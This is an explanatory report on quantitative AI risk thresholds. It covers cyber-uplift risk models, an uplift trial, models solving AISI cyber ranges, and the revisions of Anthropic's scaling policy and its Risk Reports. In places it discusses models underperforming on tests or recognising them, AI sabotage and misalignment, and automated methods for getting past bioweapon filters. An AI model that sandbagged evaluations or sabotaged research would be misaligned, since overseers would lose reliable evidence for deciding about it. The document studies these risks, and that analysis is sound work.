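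In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. Phishing had the largest proportional rise. An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk considerably further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four numbers explained most of the increase across all the scenarios. (Because the numbers multiply, the researchers divide the credit using logarithms. In the example that rises from $5 million to $13.5 million, 18% of the increase comes from the extra groups, 41% from the extra attempts and 41% from the higher success rate.)

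The estimates fell in two cases, espionage and ransomware against a large company. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But the fall may come partly from how the averages work out. For example, the baseline range for the chance of success might be 0.5% to 5.5%, with a best guess of 1.5% and an average of 2%. If a simulated expert then gives a range of 1.2% to 2% with AI and a best guess of 1.6%, the average falls to 1.6% even though the best guess has risen. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so these two results are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

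The phishing result is also less certain than it looks, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The simulated experts had to infer that ability from the model's skill at hacking. AI probably helps with phishing, but the test scores are weak evidence of how much.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Leaving out entirely new kinds of attack pushes them down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

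### How closely simulated experts matched people

SaferAI created its simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that breaks into companies' systems to test them. It prompted the model to work out what each benchmark task requires, make an estimate, and then check it for overconfidence or underconfidence. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

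On the small-company ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so if a simulated expert's figures for groups, attempts and damage were each half the human figures, the estimated total would be an eighth as large. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

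It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One person apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

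The simulated experts made a different mistake, sometimes estimating less uplift from a more capable AI even though the prompt said it could also do everything the weaker one could. They agreed with each other more than the humans did, but five copies of one model have the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people. At present, simulated experts seem more useful for finding which numbers an expert should spend time on than for replacing the expert.

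### Bayesian networks

SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to their effects. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose that an attacker's chance of getting into a hospital's network depends on whether an AI model can write working attack software and on whether the hospital has installed its security updates. (The figures are invented.)

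| Can the AI write attack software? | Are the hospital's updates installed? | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 8% |
| Yes | No | 40% |

If 70% of hospitals have installed their updates, the chance of getting into a randomly chosen hospital is 4.4% without a capable AI and 17.6% with one. A developer that thinks its model has a 50% chance of being capable would therefore estimate the chance of getting in at 11%.

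The developer then runs a test that 90% of capable models pass and 20% of incapable ones pass by luck. If its model passes, the probability that the model is capable rises from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%, and the estimated chance of getting in rises to 15%. The developer can also use the network to compare remedies. If 90% of hospitals installed their updates, the chance would fall to just under 10% with no change to the model.

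A network can also include a cause that affects several steps. Suppose the attacker must pass a second step with the same odds, 4.4% without a capable AI and 17.6% with one. Before the test, each step has an 11% chance of success, and multiplying the two chances gives 1.2%. But the same AI helps with both steps or with neither, so the true chance of passing both is the average of 17.6% squared and 4.4% squared, which is about 1.6%. Treating the steps as independent would underestimate the risk by about a quarter.

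If an AI performs below its real ability in tests, deliberately or because the testers used it badly, every risk model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would be the largest source of uncertainty in a more complete network.

### Berkeley's proposal for cyber thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley proposed using Bayesian networks to set thresholds. They first compared the cyber thresholds that AI developers had published, most of which described what a model could do. Amazon's referred to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled one, and Google's to "sufficient uplift" for additional harm at severe scale. None of these phrases specifies an amount of uplift.

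Meta instead defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as an automated attack on a well-protected network. At the time, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risks without specifying a threshold. Jackson and colleagues concluded that industry thresholds usually don't specify who would attack whom and how, and that government thresholds are vague.

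OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, is more concrete. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, though the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". When OpenAI evaluated its Astra model before release, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

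Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that a developer can see when it is approaching one. Their network would combine test results with information about attackers, victims and past incidents, and would change as new evidence arrived. In their phishing example, AI can make messages more convincing, target particular people, automate the equipment behind a campaign and increase the number of messages, but it can also help defenders detect phishing. Each of these effects becomes a variable that researchers can try to measure.

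The network can also separate an attacker's own skill from the help AI provides, and a recent case shows why this is useful. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. A risk model that tied attack difficulty to the attacker's training would have assigned this a low probability.

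The paper does not propose a specific threshold. Large networks are also hard to fill in, because an effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities but one with six needs 64, and experts would have to supply most of them.

### Would it be simpler to ask experts directly?

Critics of SaferAI's method object that scores on two benchmarks are weak evidence of what a model would do in criminals' hands. They suggest giving cybersecurity experts everything known about a new model and asking how much damage it will probably do in a year. The experts can allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as more criminals attempting attacks as they become more profitable. In the example with 60 groups, a higher success rate might attract another 30, which would raise the damage from $13.5 million to about $20 million. Heavy losses might also lead companies to improve their defences,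 which would reduce the damage.

SaferAI's researchers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation, and they plan to add realistic simulations and incident reports. They defend splitting the estimate into narrow questions because experts find these easier to answer, and experts who answer a broad question may be imagining different attacks. They also cite older research in which people estimated more accurately after breaking a problem into parts. A single figure for total damage would not show which step AI helps with most, so it would not help defenders decide what to protect. However, the researchers admit that combining the parts may introduce as much error as the narrow questions remove.

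The critics can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree with how the risk model combines the steps. In that case, a narrow range of results hides a real dispute. Estimating the total directly and modelling it step by step would be more useful together. If the experts' direct estimate was $100 million and the risk model gave $10 million, the experts could look for what one of the estimates had left out. SaferAI would like to make this comparison but has lacked the time and money.

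Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to estimate reactor risk in numbers in 1975, then partly withdrew its support in 1979 after heavy criticism. But the study had identified minor faults as a major source of danger, rather than the dramatic failures regulators feared, and such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident later that year. A rough risk model can therefore be useful before its overall estimates are reliable, although the comparison with cyber risk is imperfect because criminals adapt and reactor parts do not.

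The best test would be to compare predictions with events. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it encrypts a victim's files and threatens to publish them. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't happen, something in the risk model is wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI, criminals' methods and companies' defences all change at once.

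### A trial with 157 people

An uplift study gives more direct evidence than expert estimates, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each consisting of several tasks.

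Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with technical experience. Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

An effect can be large without being statistically significant. If there were 40 novices in each group, and 20% completed the attack without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to more than 35 points. (These figures are invented, apart from the 18-point difference.) Such a study could not show whether the true uplift was below 25 points, the limit Berkeley's researchers proposed for weapons that could cause mass casualties. Narrowing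 the interval to 7 points either side would require about 310 novices in each group.

The trial only partly tests SaferAI's estimates. RAND's participants with AI used models with working safeguards, and half of them met at least one refusal, whereas SaferAI assumed that criminals had full access. RAND also measured people's success at attacks, but not how many people would attempt one or how often. The result casts doubt on large estimates of how much the chatbots of 2025 improved an unskilled attacker's chance of success, but it is no reason to reject the other parts of SaferAI's estimate.

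One RAND finding suggests that those other parts matter. Novices gained most on the first tasks of an attack, where AI seemed to give them basic skills or the motivation to continue. In the real world, that could lead more people to attempt attacks, even if few succeed at first.

RAND's results were out of date within four weeks. The people in the trial had eight hours and mostly failed. In June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. It used models available in April and needed only simple instructions and very little supervision, for less than $20 in total.

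### When the indicator reaches its ceiling

SaferAI's curve relating test scores to damage ends at a perfect score, so two models that both solve every task in a benchmark would get the same damage estimate even if one were far more dangerous. For this reason, Murray and colleagues chose tests that were still difficult in 2025, but AI has since improved very quickly.

AISI builds much more realistic tests called cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest was Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers had reviewed its defences and had not planted any way in.

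OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

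The models had some advantages, since AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result still shows how little warning such a test can give. If a developer had required stronger safeguards once a model solved Zero Energy in four of ten runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far below the threshold and GPT-6 Astra far above it, with no model in between to show that the threshold was close.

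GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the runs were independent, its true success rate is probably above 78%. That is strong evidence that the model can break into a network like this one, but the test can't measure how far its ability extends beyond that. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, a kind of reaction by defenders that SaferAI's risk models leave out.

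*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a harder test that Irregular ran with OpenAI, a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves room to measure further progress, though another improvement in the same proportion would raise the score to about 96%. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which skilled defenders try to detect and stop the attack. Such tests would last longer and resemble real attacks more closely, but they are expensive, and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

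SaferAI's method needs new expert estimates for each new indicator, because nobody has yet worked out what a score of 38% on FrontierCyber implies for the number of successful attacks. If those estimates take eight weeks for each scenario, a new model may come out before the experts have finished.

### What the researchers have not solved

The September 2026 workshop that brought the SaferAI and Berkeley researchers together produced a list of open problems. Jackson and colleagues sort them into five groups:

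- **Structure.** Researchers have not settled which data to use, how to arrange the risk model, or whether to use several and compare them.
- **Scope and detail.** Nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime. Describing each one more precisely makes it easier to estimate but less representative of the total.
- **Evidence.** Test results, incident reports and expert opinions are difficult to combine. If experts had to consider five levels on each of two benchmarks together, they would face 25 combinations for every number instead of five.
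- **Validation and updating.** There is no agreed measure of whether a risk model is good, and its users need to keep track of assumptions that may stop being true.
- **Governance.** Somebody has to build the risk models, check them and decide how much to publish. Full publication helps critics find errors, but might also show criminals where AI would help them most.

An outside expert can't validate a risk model that a developer keeps secret, and a regulator can't rely on one that nobody has validated. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, tiered disclosure that lets some readers see more than others, and institutions with lasting responsibility for updating the risk models. Updating may be the most urgent of these for cybercrime, since a risk model that SaferAI built around the AI of late 2025 would need new indicators and estimates a year later.

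## Anthropic's scaling policy and other developers' frameworks

Developers began setting capability thresholds before anyone had a risk model to derive them from. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, more than two years before SaferAI quantified the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy and keeps a public log of the changes, so the policy is an unusually good record of what happens to a threshold as a company's models approach it.

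### The 2023 commitment

Anthropic built the first version of its scaling policy on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) explains that it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more about the models that would need them.

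GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the safeguards as required to keep catastrophic risk at "an acceptable level". Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. The company never gave a probability for "acceptable", so in practice it tolerated whatever risk remained once the listed safeguards were working.

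The first version set more exact rules for testing. Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, with a safety margin large enough that a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) before it reached the threshold. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not fully followed these rules. One round of evaluations was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

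Version 2.0, in October 2024, gave the company more flexibility. The interval grew to six months, and Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because it could not predict a model's progress well enough to justify one. It also stopped naming the tests in advance. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was sensible because tests go out of date, as the cyber benchmarks did, but it replaced a measurement that outsiders could check with employees' judgement.

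From 14 May 2025, version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to protect a model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month. It reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to apply its thresholds. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It rewrote its scaling policy two weeks later.

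### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four thresholds, shortened here.

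| If AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security against theft |
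| Plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and improve security, alignment checks and tests of safeguards | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive |

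Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

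Neither commitment covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic added a sentence to version 3.1 to clarify that it may still pause in that situation, but it has not promised to.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself in public. It says these are not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete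 on 6 October. An outsider can follow a goal like this more easily than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the goal.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had described its highest level of security for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

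These reasons rest on the argument that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but Anthropic said this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

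Critics say Anthropic broke its word. In October 2024, it was still describing a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", and it had made a similar promise with other developers at the Seoul summit. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and losing ground to competitors was the most predictable harm. People who took jobs at Anthropic, or who argued against stricter laws because companies were restraining themselves, may have relied on the promise.

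Anthropic's defenders can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that it changed the text openly. The company says the situation it feared, a pause by one developer while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. The older versions also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. And a company that finds a rule too hard to keep may be tempted to decide, each time, that its model is just under the threshold, which is less honest than dropping the rule.

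These replies show that Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but they do not help anyone who relied on the pause. A commitment gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it as the threshold approaches. The argument from competition is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief in a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If they were following Anthropic's example, they may also follow its retreat from the pause commitment.

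### What a Risk Report must argue

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. For each kind of threat, staff must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. They must also discuss whether the models have crossed a threshold and whether the company meets its own recommendations for the industry. They must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risk.

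The last step is the closest the policy comes to stating a risk tolerance. It resembles the middle band of British safety law, but the British system also has an upper band, where benefits hardly matter, and an outside regulator who judges the case. Version 3.4 sets no upper limit and gives no probability of catastrophe that Anthropic would accept. It is more specific about severity, since its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

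Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide what to do about the risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and it justifies going ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. These extra requirements are a reasonable precaution, because every developer in a race can make the same argument.

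The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

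In 2026, Anthropic arranged reviews that the policy did not yet require. The main reviewer was METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models. In May, METR (2026) found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was "very low", and Anthropic prepared changes to the text. In October, METR's staff examined the next report's section on misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither. It has since given METR much wider access.

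### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four ratings rose, neither above "low". It adds that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but that Anthropic was less confident in it because its models had reached the ceiling of its best tests.

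Anthropic had announced that Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but it expresses these ratings in words. The argument for the misalignment rating, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides into eight claims, also relies on verbal estimates of likelihood. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

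Suppose, using invented percentages, that one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is then 1% × 30% = 0.3%. A second reader who takes the phrases to mean 5% and 55% gets 5% × 45% = 2.25%, more than seven times as much. Both could accept every claim in the report and still disagree about whether the company should continue.

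The report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous answers about biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered about 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic took eleven months to notice. A key control indicator that measured how well the filters worked would have missed this unless it also measured the share of traffic that went through them.

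### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. The company worries that if AI makes AI research much faster, every other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone can prepare for it.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

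Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so models improve as if compute had grown 9-fold. At double that rate, models would make two years of this progress in one, as if compute had grown 81-fold.

To reach that pace, AI has to do much more than double researchers' output. If compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the other 27-fold, or three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra (2026) reasons similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and, after allowing for good ideas becoming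 harder to find, estimates about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Anthropic has revised the definition repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one, but did not make clear whether this meant AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified AI progress. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI's help only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI keeps it at the old speed, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic would not count this, because the gains might continue to be cancelled out. The change is defensible, since the threshold concerns runaway improvement, but it made the threshold harder to meet and took effect a week before the date that the August report covers.

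### The August estimate and METR's reviews

In the public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

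METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that means 76-fold progress in a year, compared with the 81-fold needed to meet the threshold. This gap is much smaller than any of these methods can measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

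On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader investigation. Its team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up factor depends heavily on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. In the same example, factors of 1.1, 1.4 and 2.9 mean 11-fold, 22-fold and 585-fold progress in a year.

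The public can't settle the question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might help a rival do the same, but outsiders are left to rely on METR's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the public text alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

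### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic reported its position in documents for investors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

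A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because this one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But the policy's requirement for outside review and its commitments to delay apply to a "highly capable" *model*, so if the company has met the threshold and no model has, it is unclear whether any of those rules apply yet.

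Acting on an expectation makes sense for this danger because benchmark scores lag research by some months, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders cannot check the expectation. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. A company could also use a private forecast to put off meeting a threshold.

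Under the 2023 policy, a company in this position would have had to put the next set of safeguards in place or pause. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold mostly confirms plans that were already under way. These plans include ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and better tests of safeguards. Anthropic had declared the last of these goals complete a month earlier. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

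Anthropic then went further than its policy required. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself. His decision is evidence for the defenders' view that the company can restrain itself without a binding rule. However, Amodei chose the length of the delay and can end it when he likes, and a binding rule would have limited that discretion.

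Judging whether a model has reached this threshold is likely to become harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' AI research abilities are becoming more difficult to measure.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other large developers also use capability thresholds but attach different consequences to them. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025).

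| Developer | What triggers action | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Tests warn that a model may reach a "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research | A response plan, protection against theft, and a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
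| Meta | A model would significantly help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack ("High") or uniquely enable one ("Critical") | At High, no release until safeguards lower the risk; at Critical, a stop to development | Senior leaders |
| Anthropic | A model or the pace of research meets one of four thresholds | The company's planned safeguards, a published risk assessment and, in limited cases, delay | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust in some cases |

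Meta promises the toughest response, which is to stop development. But its Critical level applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta's model would not be unique if criminals could do the same with a rival's, so the baseline moves, and the threshold becomes harder to cross as other companies' models improve.

OpenAI comes closest to stating how much harm is too much. It defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk threshold also needs a likelihood, and OpenAI does not state how likely such harm would have to be before it refused to release a model. "Sufficient" safeguards could therefore leave a one in a hundred chance of severe harm, or one in a million.

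Competition affects these frameworks too. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind has written that its approach may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections. Anthropic's rewrite was a bigger change because of what it had promised before, but it left the company with a position similar to its rivals'.

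In all four companies, insiders make the final decision. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic, but it could not stop a release.

### What a safety case can show

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, the kind of argument that British nuclear operators have to make. The company now reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before public release. This is better than a single check before release, because a model that can sabotage research or break into computers may be dangerous even while only employees have access to it.

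A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not enable a serious cyberattack when we offer it to the public with these safeguards". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones. It might argue that the model can't carry out such an attack alone, that filters will stop most people who ask for help, and that staff will catch the rest before they do much damage. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results for the model, attempts by skilled testers to get past the filters, and records of how quickly staff respond.

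This format makes an argument easier to challenge. If AISI's cyber range shows that the model can break into a well-defended network unaided, the first claim fails, and readers can see that the case now depends on the filters and the staff. If a developer publishes only a test score, readers have to guess what it was meant to prove. A safety case can also be written for a model with a new combination of abilities that no fixed list of tests covers.

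However, a safety case can't establish how much risk is acceptable. A British nuclear operator argues that its risk is within limits a regulator has published. If an AI developer argues only that risk is "sufficiently" low, its own reviewers have to decide what that means after the company has already paid to train the model.

A carefully reasoned argument can also rest on a false premise. Anyone who assumed in late 2025 that Anthropic's biological weapons filters covered all of its traffic would have been wrong. Misleading test results are a more serious problem, especially if the model can recognise a test. Nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete, either. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's misalignment argument is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", and the evidence for such a claim is mostly that people have looked for other threats and not found them.

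Developers therefore need someone whose job is to look for flaws in the argument, ideally someone they can't dismiss. They also have to reassess the case when they change the model, its safeguards or who can use it.

### How the frameworks scored

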